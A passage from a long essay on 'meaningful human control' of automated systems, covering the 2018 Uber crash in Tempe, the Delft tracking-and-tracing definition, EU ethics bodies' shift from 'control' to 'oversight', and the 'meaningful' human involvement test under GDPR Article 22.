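Understanding was probably split between the engineers and the driver, much as it is between the programmers and commanders in the Delft example. The engineers must have known when the car would not brake, and they relied on the driver for those cases. The driver was responsible but behaved as if the car needed little help. Apparently nobody both understood how the software and a bored driver would fail together and recognized that they would be responsible for the result. This is an inference from how the company worked, since the investigators did not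 set out to establish what each employee felt responsible for.

The driver in Tempe was roughly a human in the loop, though strictly she was *on* the loop, supervising a car that drove itself. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them. Describing the crash in these terms focuses attention on her, and the NTSB did name her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber's failures carry more weight under the Delft definition, because control depends on whether the arrangement could have responded to a person in the road and on who understood that it might not. The definition does not excuse the driver,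 since tracing requires at least one responsible person but allows several.

Uber's fixes fit the definition fairly well, although the company was not trying to apply it. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber also put two people in each car again and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

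### Four properties for developers

Philosophers can apply tracking and tracing to a crash after it happens, but developers need to know what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and with a hiring system that scores video interviews from candidates' faces, words and tone of voice.

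1. **The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it.** Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Uber's in Tempe comprised mapped roads, speeds up to 45 miles per hour, and no heavy rain or snow. The moral version adds the conditions in which people *ought* to use the system. A hammer can hit a nail or a person, and its owner ought to use it only on nails. In Tempe, a moral domain might have excluded roads that people often cross on foot until the software could deal with them.

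2. **People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.** The dangerous case in driving is one in which the person believes that the car is in control while the car's software is set to leave control to the person. In hiring, the software and the employer may mean different things by "creativity" or "teamwork", and then the score does not measure what the employer wants.

3. **People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that waits until the last second before it warns its driver breaks this rule, because the driver has full authority to steer and no time to do it. The Tempe alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. A manager who signs off on the software's list of candidates without looking into it has the same problem, with authority on paper but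 too little involvement to use it.

4. **Explicit links connect what the machine does to people who know that they are responsible.** The link has to work in both directions. An employer who sets the passing score should realise that this is a moral decision about who gets a chance. And if the software rejects a candidate, it should be easy to find out which human decisions led to that result. In Tempe the backward link was good, since investigators could reconstruct events to a fraction of a second and explain the design choices behind them. The forward link, the awareness beforehand, was much weaker.

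The fourth property is stricter than the original definition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The 2018 version requires only that a person with the right understanding exists, while the fourth property also requires developers to log the decisions so that others can check. The ratio of responsibility, authority and ability is probably the most useful of the proposals, because a regulator could ask for each separately. The evidence for the four properties is thin, though. They came out of the group's structured brainstorming and two imagined scenarios, so they are a reasoned proposal rather than tested results.

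### Whose reasons count?

Tracking refers to the "relevant" human moral reasons without specifying whose. A passenger late for a flight has a reason to want the car to speed, a pedestrian has a reason to want it to go slowly, and the manufacturer may want a smooth ride. The definition itself requires only that the reasons be human, and they may belong to designers or legislators as much as to users.

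In a weapons example from the 2018 paper, a commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon *is* under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly culpable. This is the right answer if the purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps, since there is no gap here. But it would do little to satisfy Article 36, which wanted human control so that people would apply the law to each attack.

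The example also shows a problem with the word "relevant". For cars, the relevant reasons are those that society has set down in traffic law, whatever the driver thinks, but for the unlawful attack they are the commander's own. If the operator's own reasons were the relevant ones for cars too, a taxi company that programmed its cars to ignore speed limits would have proper control of them. The commander's weapon would fail the tracking condition if the relevant reasons for an attack were those set down in law.

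Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour, and they acknowledge that people who accept the definition may still disagree about which reasons count in a given setting. They think designers must settle this first, case by case, which means that many of the moral decisions are made before anyone applies the definition. Even Veluwenkamp, a sympathetic researcher who was among the proponents of the four properties, thought the framework needed repair. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to remove an ambiguity in it and make it easier for designers to use.

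### Can anyone measure tracking?

The definition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably", so there should be some way to test whether it does. But tracking concerns how the system would respond in situations that have not occurred, and nobody can list them all.

Engineers can test a sample of possible situations. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have performed. It ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, according to the NTSB. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real results might have been worse. Meaningful human control could be tested in the same way, by changing the relevant facts and checking whether the car's behaviour changes with them,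 though Volvo did not design its simulation for this purpose.

A simulation cannot determine whether 17 out of 20 is enough. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that depends on a "reasonable threshold" that varies with the system's purpose; a hospital robot, for instance, should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop. A simulation can also vary a walking speed much more easily than a reason such as respect for a job applicant's privacy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will stay blurred, partly because people disagree about them, and that no yes-or-no check can establish whether a system is within them. Tracking therefore looks measurable for concrete safety reasons but, for now, a matter of judgement for most other reasons.

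### Is the definition too broad to forbid anything?

A critic could go further and argue that any developer can meet the definition, because the system tracks some human's reasons and a company of a thousand people surely includes someone "in a position to understand" it. Liu and Xu write that meaningful human control works more as a philosophy of control than as a specific theory people can act on.

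Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of 2018 could not track what the law of war requires, so under their definition a weapon that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. The wolf detector also fails to meet the definition, however accurate it is on familiar pictures. So does an organisation in which one group has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility, even if each group does its job. Requiring one person to have both is quite demanding for a large company, and Uber probably did not meet that requirement in 2018.

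Still, nearly every one of these verdicts depends on a premise from outside the definition, such as the law of war or a view about how much understanding is enough. Whoever supplies the premise decides how strict the definition is. As shown above, a lenient reader could conclude that Uber met the tracing condition because the driver had been trained. The two conditions are also only necessary ones, so the definition can show that control is missing but cannot prove that it is present. It is better suited to finding what went wrong, or might go wrong, than to licensing a product.

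### From control to command

In their 2025 chapter, Liu and Xu try to make the idea more definite by tying it to risk. For routine work such as data entry, the AI may decide alone. For moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, it may propose decisions, but people must supervise. In high-risk work, such as surgery or autonomous weapons, it may only support a human who makes the final decision. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and must then act on the change.

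This is clearer than tracking and tracing, but for high-risk work it again requires a person at the controls, which the Delft definition does not. Liu and Xu themselves note that autonomous systems can act faster than people react, and a car in traffic, which is a high-risk system, cannot wait for a person to make the final decision about each turn of the wheel. For cars, they instead ask society to agree on the ethical priorities beforehand, which is much closer to the Delft view.

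In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make the opposite proposal, from military robotics. They argue that control is the wrong thing to ask for as robots become more capable, because it presupposes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and because it keeps armed forces from gaining the technology's advantages. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which distinguishes command, covering responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, from control, which is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

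Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, to machines, with changes where needed. In mission command, the commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. The commander's functions are to establish the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress.

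Their criticism applies to people who want an operator to approve every strike. It hardly applies to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who had already written that control does not require direct operation. A commander who sets the intent and constraints for a machine that reliably follows them would satisfy tracking. But mission command rests on trust between people, and a lieutenant who misuses his freedom is himself responsible. A machine that fails to follow its instructions cannot be responsible, so the commander who delegates to it needs some other answer to the responsibility gap. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they mark several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

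Uber's managers had in effect commanded their cars in this way. They chose the routes, capped the speed, ruled out trips in bad weather and left the driving to the software. But they neglected to monitor the car and the woman they had hired to watch it.

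## European ethics bodies, 2017 to 2021

On 9 March 2018, nine days before the crash in Tempe, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies extended "meaningful human control" from weapons to AI in general in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group is an independent body that has advised the President of the European Commission since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Because the Commission proposes EU laws, its advisers' vocabulary can end up in legislation. Trade unionists, company researchers and members of the European Parliament also wrote about human control over AI between 2017 and 2021, though not all in the same words.

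### The statement of March 2018

The group's fifteen members thought there was "a broad consensus" among people debating autonomous weapons and automated vehicles that moral responsibility depends on meaningful human control. They acknowledged that the principle "was first suggested for constraining the development and utilisation of future weapon systems". A footnote credits Article 36 and gives the year 2015, although Article 36 had published its demand in 2013. The members understood the principle to mean that people, "not computers and their algorithms", should have the final say, so that they also bear the moral responsibility.

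The members' most direct reason for applying a weapons rule to call centres and share trading was that the software of an autonomous weapon is "not very different" from software in civilian use. Taken alone, this is a weak reason. Article 36 had asked for human control because weapons kill people and because the law of war requires a judgement about each attack. Both points would hold even if a weapon used the same image recognition as a parcel sorter.

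The members' argument from human dignity is stronger. They held that people must be able to intervene and take part meaningfully in matters that concern human beings, and that it is wrong to decide about people as one decides about objects or data. Christof Heyns had objected to autonomous weapons on similar grounds. The ethics group applied the objection to much less drastic decisions, such as classifying people and imposing fines, which it listed among the things machines already did without direct human control. Someone could accept the argument for decisions to kill but not for decisions to issue a parking fine.

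The members also put "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout. In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to set norms for oneself. The members thought only people have this capacity, so they concluded that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto a machine. But this doesn't close the responsibility gap, because it doesn't follow that some person is responsible. The members asked whether humans would become moral "crumple zones", inserted into a system just to absorb liability, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Nine days later, the safety driver in Tempe was arguably in that position.

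The statement ends with nine principles, including dignity, autonomy, responsibility, democracy, privacy and sustainability. Meaningful human control is not one of them, but the autonomy principle covers part of its content. Under that principle, people should have control over these systems and knowledge about them, and should be free to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions to them. The systems also need to be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or shut them down. These demands are close to the elements that Roff and Moyes had listed for weapons, but the phrase "meaningful human control" occurs only in the discussion before the list. The list uses "meaningful" once, in a possible right to "meaningful human contact".

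### Van den Hoven's part in the text

The group included Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the two Delft philosophers who had published a general definition of meaningful human control less than two weeks before the statement. He was also the group's rapporteur for the statement, the person who normally prepares a draft for the others to discuss. His university called him the "sole rapporteur".

He therefore very likely brought the passage on meaningful human control into the statement. The passage also resembles his paper in discussing weapons together with cars and in valuing control because responsibility depends on it. But the members did not cite the paper or mention tracking or tracing. They wrote that attention now had to turn to what meaningful human control over weapons is and how to institute it, a question to which the paper had proposed an answer. He may have thought his own theory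 too new or too technical for a joint text, or his colleagues may not have wanted to endorse it. The statement expresses the members' collective opinion and does not identify who wrote which sentence.

The case is very strong evidence of borrowing. The members named Article 36 as their source, and their rapporteur had published on the weapons debate before they adopted the text.

### How settled the principle was in 2018

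The members overstated how widely others had accepted the principle. Hardly anyone outside the weapons debate was using the phrase "meaningful human control" yet, so few people can have shared a "broad consensus" about vehicles.

They also wrote that a majority of the parties to the CCW had endorsed the principle that states should prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". They attributed this to the UN General Assembly in 2016. The words match a recommendation that two independent experts, Heyns and Kiai, made in 2016 on policing demonstrations. The confusion probably arose because the UN issues reports to its Human Rights Council as General Assembly documents.

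Eighty-two countries took part when states met in Geneva a month after the statement, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Bonnie Docherty told the delegates that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force, but that most just called it "human control". Both organisations were campaigning for a ban and had no reason to understate their support. So in 2018 states widely agreed on "human control", but not on "meaningful" or on a ban. The ethics group had made the principle seem much more settled than it was.

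### "Human in command" in 2017

Trade unionists had made a similar demand a year earlier through the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other organised interests. On its own initiative, the committee drew up an opinion on the consequences of AI for the economy and society, which it adopted on 31 May 2017 (European Economic and Social Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's Workers' Group.

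Muller asked for a "human-in-command approach" in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". In the European Economic and Social Committee's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that people should have not only technical control of AI but also command of "if, when and how" they use it. City A.M.'s *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* quotes her examples, which include whether people want AI to provide care or make medical decisions at all. An operator with a veto cannot settle such questions, because they arise before anyone buys the machine.

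According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she said that a human should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. In other cases the machine may decide, provided that a human can explain its reasons. She dismissed criminal liability for machines as absurd, because "there will always be a natural person to pursue". The Delft philosophers would have found this too optimistic, since it may not be fair to convict the person prosecutors can find.

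The opinion covered eleven areas of concern, from labour to warfare. According to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the committee also supported the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It therefore knew of the weapons campaign and agreed with its main demand. Still, the committee seems more likely to have developed "human in command" independently than to have taken it from the campaign, though their contact makes some influence possible. The campaign's phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the committee used neither the word "meaningful" nor the limitation to single actions. "Command" sounds military, but it is also ordinary English for being in charge, and a body that represents workers has its own reasons to ask who is in charge of a machine.

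### From "control" to "oversight"

On the day of the ethics group's statement, three European commissioners announced that they would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter, Muller welcomed the plan and said it fully took up the committee's 2017 request. She became one of the expert group's 52 members. Others came from universities, consumer and trade union organisations, and companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. Van den Hoven was not a member, but his Delft colleague Aimee van Wynsberghe was.

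The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its first text, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in December 2018. "Meaningful human control" occurs in it once, in a paragraph on lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes as systems that can operate without such control "over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The draft cites a European Parliament resolution passed in September 2018 that uses almost identical wording.

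For all other AI, the draft has a requirement called "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". The more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. How much human oversight it needs, and how early, depends on its effect on individuals and society. People who use the system at work must be allowed to depart from its recommendations.

The draft did not drop "control" completely. A checklist at the end has questions on whether developers have provided for "human control, if needed, in each stage", and whether there is a "stop button" for systems that learn by themselves.

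The public sent more than 500 comments on the draft, and the members presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them in seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. The first is "human agency and oversight". Oversight can place a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

The December draft had not mentioned a human "in command", Muller's phrase from 2017. The final requirement on oversight included her phrase but not van den Hoven's, at least in the Commission's summary. The obvious explanation is personal contact, since she sat on the group and he didn't, although one of the 500 comments may have suggested the phrase.

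The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), a communication to the other EU institutions, also links the two groups by stating that the guidelines build "in particular" on the work of the ethics group and of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. This is consistent with influence running from Article 36 through the ethics group to the guidelines, but the remark concerns the ethics group's work as a whole, and the High-Level Expert Group gave a different origin for oversight.

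PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the opening of the final requirement, which derives oversight from "the principle of respect for human autonomy". That principle came from AI4People, an academic project that had compared the ethics group's nine principles with 36 others, sorted them under four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just) and added a fifth, explicability. In medicine, autonomy is why a doctor needs a patient's consent. It protects the person affected by a decision, whereas campaigners wanted control over weapons mainly so that whoever attacks would make a judgement and answer for it. When a bank uses software to decide on loans, the applicant's autonomy and the loan officer's responsibility are separate concerns, and an arrangement can protect one without protecting the other.

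### Parliament's resolutions

The European Parliament had come to the phrase through the weapons debate. In July 2018 it called for an international ban on weapons that "lack human control over the use of force", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. That wording did not include "meaningful", but on 12 September Parliament passed a resolution specifically on autonomous weapons, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, that asked EU governments to agree on a common position ensuring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes the further words "including during deployment", so a judgement at the design stage would not have been enough.

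In their resolution on autonomous weapons, members of the European Parliament cited their sources. The University of Pretoria's *UP law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that Heyns's research was one of the main ones. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), from the AI research centre CHAI, quotes a clause that refers to open letters by AI researchers and company founders. The resolution did not carry the phrase "meaningful human control" into civilian AI, because it concerns only weapons. According to Parliament's summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, the members also called "human involvement and oversight" central to decisions to kill, so the word "oversight" was evidently not reserved for civilian matters.

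In January 2021 the European Parliament extended the phrase "meaningful human control" to civilian AI. The resolution began as a report by its legal affairs committee, with the French member Gilles Lebreton as rapporteur, and passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Parliament's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, states that AI used "in a military and a civil context" must be under meaningful human control. Someone must always be able to "correct, halt or disable it" if, for example, it behaves in an unforeseen way or a third party interferes with it. People must also keep ultimate responsibility, and the person responsible for a decision must be identifiable.

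The 2021 resolution recalls Parliament's earlier demand about weapons and applies the same distinctive phrase to both military and civilian AI in a single sentence. The phrase very probably came from that earlier demand. The sentence was already in the committee's report, according to the drafting record on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work. It is less clear who first proposed adding civilian AI. Members may have followed the ethics group, or they may have included civilian AI simply because the resolution dealt with both kinds.

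The European Parliament did not use its terms consistently. While the foreign affairs committee was preparing its opinion for the 2021 resolution, members proposed amendments demanding "human oversight" of AI in combat. Parliament's press release *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* calls for humans to be able to exert "meaningful control" in a section headed "Military use and human oversight".

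### The wording side by side

Bold type marks where "oversight" takes the place of "meaningful human control".

| Text | Term | Applies to | Evidence of borrowing from the weapons debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic and Social Committee, May 2017 | "human-in-command" | AI in general | Weak: the committee supported a weapons ban, but its phrase has no known source there |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, March 2018 | "Meaningful Human Control" | Weapons, vehicles and AI in general | Explicit citation of Article 36, and a rapporteur who had written about the weapons debate |
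| European Parliament, September 2018 | "meaningful human control"; also "human involvement and oversight" | Weapons | Explicit citation of Heyns |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, draft of December 2018 | "meaningful human control" for weapons; **"human oversight"** for the rest | AI in general, with a paragraph on weapons | Explicit citation of Parliament for weapons; indirect at most for oversight |
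| Final guidelines, April 2019 | **"human agency and oversight"** | AI in general | Indirect at most, through the ethics group |
| European Parliament, January 2021 | "meaningful human control" | Military and civilian AI | Strong: distinctive wording, in a text that recalls the demand about weapons |

The change happened at different times across the EU. Parliament applied "meaningful human control" to civilian AI almost two years after the guidelines had used "oversight" instead.

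### One fraud list under four texts

Suppose a city uses software to choose which benefit recipients to investigate for fraud. The software flags 200 households a week, and one official goes through the list. If she spends a full forty-hour week on it, she has twelve minutes for each household.

- Under the committee's 2017 opinion, people would first have to decide whether the city should leave this choice to software at all.
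- Under the ethics group's statement, humans must ultimately remain in control and bear the responsibility, and the households must be able to count on meaningful human intervention.
- Under the draft guidelines of December 2018, the official must be free to strike a household off the list, and the city must supervise the software more closely because a fraud investigation can do serious harm.
- Under Parliament's 2021 resolution, someone must be able to correct the software or switch it off when it misbehaves, and the person responsible for the decision must be identifiable.

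An IT manager with an off switch could satisfy much of Parliament's formula without seeing a household's file. The city would still have to name the official who decides, but this would not give her more time. Parliament thus used the strongest phrase but set a rather weak test for it. The draft guidelines gave the official some power over each case, although they used a milder word. Article 36 had wanted a person to judge every attack, and the draft came closer to that than the resolution did.

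None of the four texts set a standard by which the city could judge whether twelve minutes is enough, and none provided for penalties. The ethics group and the committee gave advice. Organisations could endorse the guidelines voluntarily, and Parliament called on others to act in its resolution.

### Why "oversight"?

The High-Level Expert Group gave no reason in its draft for preferring "oversight". It took its principles from AI4People, which drew on published lists. The ethics group had left meaningful human control out of its list of nine principles, so anyone summarising that list would have lost the phrase without having to reject it. These steps are on record, but it is an inference that they explain the choice of word.

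The members also wanted requirements that vary with the stakes, and they contrasted software that recommends songs with software that recommends a critical medical treatment. "Oversight" suits this range because it can mean anything from a look at monthly statistics to approval of each case, whereas "control" over a song list sounds excessive. Their wish to vary the requirement is documented, but this reason for choosing the word is not. They could also have varied "control", which Roff and Moyes treated as a matter of degree.

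A desire to keep civilian AI apart from weapons may have played a part. The paragraph on weapons was in a section that had "sparked lively discussions", and the members had not agreed on how much concern its topics deserved. EU diplomats held that policy on autonomous weapons should not hamper civilian AI research, according to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). People who shared that worry might not have wanted a campaign slogan in a rule for hospitals and banks. This is conjecture, since the diplomats were discussing arms control measures, not vocabulary.

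The idea that the companies in the group wanted a weaker word is even more speculative. They had an interest in lighter duties, and the draft links Europe's ethical approach to its competitiveness. But nothing in the draft shows a company asking for "oversight", and a group trying to weaken the requirement would probably not have asked developers about a stop button.

Perhaps nobody thought of "oversight" as a substitute for "control". The draft's checklist uses the phrase "human oversight or control", and members of Parliament moved between the two words even when discussing weapons. If the drafters regarded the words as near-synonyms, they would have seen "oversight" as a convenient heading, not a retreat from "control". This explanation, together with the omission from the list of nine, seems the most likely because it fits how people in both institutions wrote. The choice mattered more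 once the EU began to legislate and put "human oversight" into Article 14 of the AI Act.

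## "Meaningful" human involvement in data protection law

The European ethics bodies could only recommend human control over AI, but the EU's main privacy law, the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already had a binding rule on decisions made by machines in Article 22. The article does not require human involvement to be *meaningful*. Data protection authorities added that word in guidance in 2017, and judges in Amsterdam took a similar approach in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had shut. The United Kingdom has since put the word into a statute.

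### How "solely" invites a nominal reviewer

Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: software that automatically refuses an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still leave such decisions to a machine in three situations:

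- It needs the decision in order to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

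Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank whose software refuses loans by itself has to fit one of the three exceptions, explain the logic and employ people to hear objections. If the bank pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal, it can argue that a person took part and that Article 22 therefore does not apply. Other data protection rules would still bind the bank, but it would escape the strictest ones at little cost, since a clerk who spends ten seconds on each case can confirm 360 refusals in an hour.

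Article 22 therefore gives humans two different roles. Human review before the decision may take a case outside the article, while human intervention afterwards, at the applicant's request, is a safeguard that the article requires.

### A rule from 1978

The rule is much older than the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred governments and companies from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of automatic processing that described their profile or personality. The rule for courts omitted the word "solely". Judges could not base such a judgement on this kind of processing at all, so a court could not have complied by adding a nominal reviewer.

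The EU adopted a similar provision as Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of Article 22. Bygrave quotes the European Commission's reasons for it. In 1990 the Commission worried that people would lose their influence over powerful institutions if those institutions based decisions on a person's "data shadow" alone. In 1992, 21 years before Article 36's paper on weapons, it also described automation bias. It said that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate his own responsibilities.

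The Commission also wrote in 1992 that "human judgement must have its place". It gave the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. It suggested that a bank could approve loan applications automatically, but that after a negative score the bank might have to delay its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

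Bygrave anticipated a problem with the word "solely". People write the programs, so on a very strict reading no decision is ever solely automated. He rejected this reading because it would leave the provision with no practical effect. In his view, a decision is solely automated if nobody actively exercises "real influence" on its outcome, even if the organisation formally attributes it to a person. Article 36 made much the same argument in 2013, when it refused to count setting a weapon's parameters as human control.

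### The guidance of 2017 and 2018

The Article 29 Working Party, a joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, put the word "meaningful" into European guidance. It was named after an article of the 1995 directive and has no connection with the disarmament group Article 36. It adopted a draft of the guidance on 3 October 2017 and invited comments until 28 November, as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a privacy think tank, noted in its response. The final version followed on 6 February 2018.

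In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, a review has to meet these conditions:

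- **Substance.** The oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".
- **Authority and competence.** The reviewer must be able to change the decision in both senses. A clerk who has to ask a manager before approving a loan lacks authority. A manager who cannot tell what the score rests on has authority but may lack competence.
- **Information.** The reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

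The authorities also asked organisations to record, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, how much humans are involved and at what stage. This makes a false claim about human involvement easier to detect, because an inspector can compare the record with what the reviewers do.

The final version added the record request and made three other changes to the Article 29 Working Party's draft that affect the test. The draft required the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data", which for a bank might mean thousands of transactions per customer. The final version says "all the relevant data", which is more realistic, but somebody must decide what is relevant. If the bank decides, it may show the reviewer only what the software used, and she will then have little reason to disagree with the software.

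The authorities also replaced "human intervention" with "human involvement" in the sentence that introduces the test. They did not explain the change, but it helps distinguish the reviewer from the person who intervenes later as a safeguard. Finally, they reworded an example of a loan decided entirely by an algorithm. In the draft, the algorithm decided without "meaningful human input", and a bank might have argued that writing the program was input. In the final text, it decides without a "prior and meaningful assessment by a human", so neither the programmer's work nor a review after the refusal would count.

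The guidance sets no minimum time for a review. The city official who has twelve minutes for each household on a fraud list could not tell from it whether that is enough, but she would know to ask whether she can remove a household, whether she understands why the software flagged it, and whether she can read what matters in the file in that time. The bank's clerk, who has ten seconds, clearly does not meet the guidance's standard.

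### Honest automation

The authorities accepted automated decisions without a human reviewer in some cases. They gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically. The contract exception may then apply, and rejected candidates would have the right to human intervention. Under this approach, an employer who admits that software made the decision and provides the safeguards is better placed than one who uses token human review.

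The incentive to pretend that a human is involved depends partly on whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. The 1995 directive let countries choose. According to Bygrave, Norway gave people a right they could exercise if they wished, while Belgium prohibited the automated decisions. If people only have a right to object, a bank can automate its refusals and wait for objections. Under a prohibition, it needs an exception from the start, or a human whose involvement takes the decision outside the rule.

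The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition and defended this reading in the final guidelines. They argued, among other things, that the consent exception would otherwise make little sense, since nobody can both consent to a decision and object to it. The EU's highest court reached the same conclusion in 2023. A prohibition protects people who never complain, but it also gives the bank more reason to use a nominal reviewer, so the "token gesture" test is needed too.

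### Did the test come from the weapons debate?

By October 2017 "meaningful human control" had been in circulation for four years, and Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai had already brought it into human rights law, so the drafters could have come across it. But none of the works that the Article 29 Working Party lists at the end of the guidelines as having taken into account concerns weapons. The list includes the authorities' own earlier opinions, Council of Europe texts, regulators' papers on big data, a 2007 Australian guide to automated administrative decisions, and academic articles on the right to an explanation. The draft's list had no weapons sources either.

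A missing citation does not settle the matter. The list also omits Bygrave, although his phrase "real influence on the outcome" closely resembles the authorities' "actual influence on the result". The drafters may have known his work, or they may have drawn the same conclusion from the same legal text. The list also leaves out *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017), a chapter that compared Article 22 with its predecessor a few months before the draft appeared.

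Personal links are harder to check because the authorities issued the guidelines jointly, without crediting individual authors. An official who had followed the Geneva talks might have suggested the word "meaningful". The phrase "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" was already in the October 2017 draft, so it cannot have come from the Delft definition or the European Group on Ethics' statement, which both appeared in 2018.

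The word "meaningful" in the guidelines may instead have come from the GDPR itself. Three of its articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the drafters quoted that phrase in the guidelines. The adjective was fairly new there too, since the 1995 directive had referred only to "knowledge of the logic involved". In both the GDPR and the guidelines, it rules out compliance in name only. A bank that sends an applicant forty pages of formulas, for example, has not given her information she can use.

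The two uses still differ, because meaningful information has to be understandable to the person who receives it, while meaningful oversight has to be able to change the result. The resemblance also depends partly on English. Dutch lawyers call the same entitlement a right to *nuttige informatie*, or "useful information" (Metikoš, 2023), which would not suggest "meaningful human control". The GDPR's phrase is more likely than the campaign's to have suggested the word, but anyone who wants the opposite of a "token gesture" may well write "meaningful" without borrowing it from either.

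On this evidence, the two fields converged. Both had rules or promises that depended on a person's presence, and the easiest way to satisfy such a rule is to add someone who has no effect on the decision. A government can point to an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, and a bank to a clerk who clicks "confirm". Whoever writes the rule therefore has to specify that the person must have information, authority and an opportunity to change the outcome.

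The legal consequences, however, are nearly opposite. Article 36 wanted meaningful control to be a duty, so that a weapon without it would be unlawful, whereas meaningful involvement releases an organisation from duties under Article 22. If software refuses a loan application, the applicant may have a right under that article to contest the refusal, but she has no such right if a careful loan officer refuses it. In that case she may also have less right to an explanation. Metikoš reports that scholars disagree on whether the right to information about a decision's logic covers every automated decision or only those within Article 22.

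### Uber's human in the loop

The first important court tests involved ride-hailing companies. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver who brought three cases in Amsterdam against Uber and its competitor Ola, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The drivers wanted fuller access to the data the companies held about them. In 2021 the judges in the Ola case found that the company had subjected its workers to automated decisions as Article 22 defines them. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge no court had made such a finding before.

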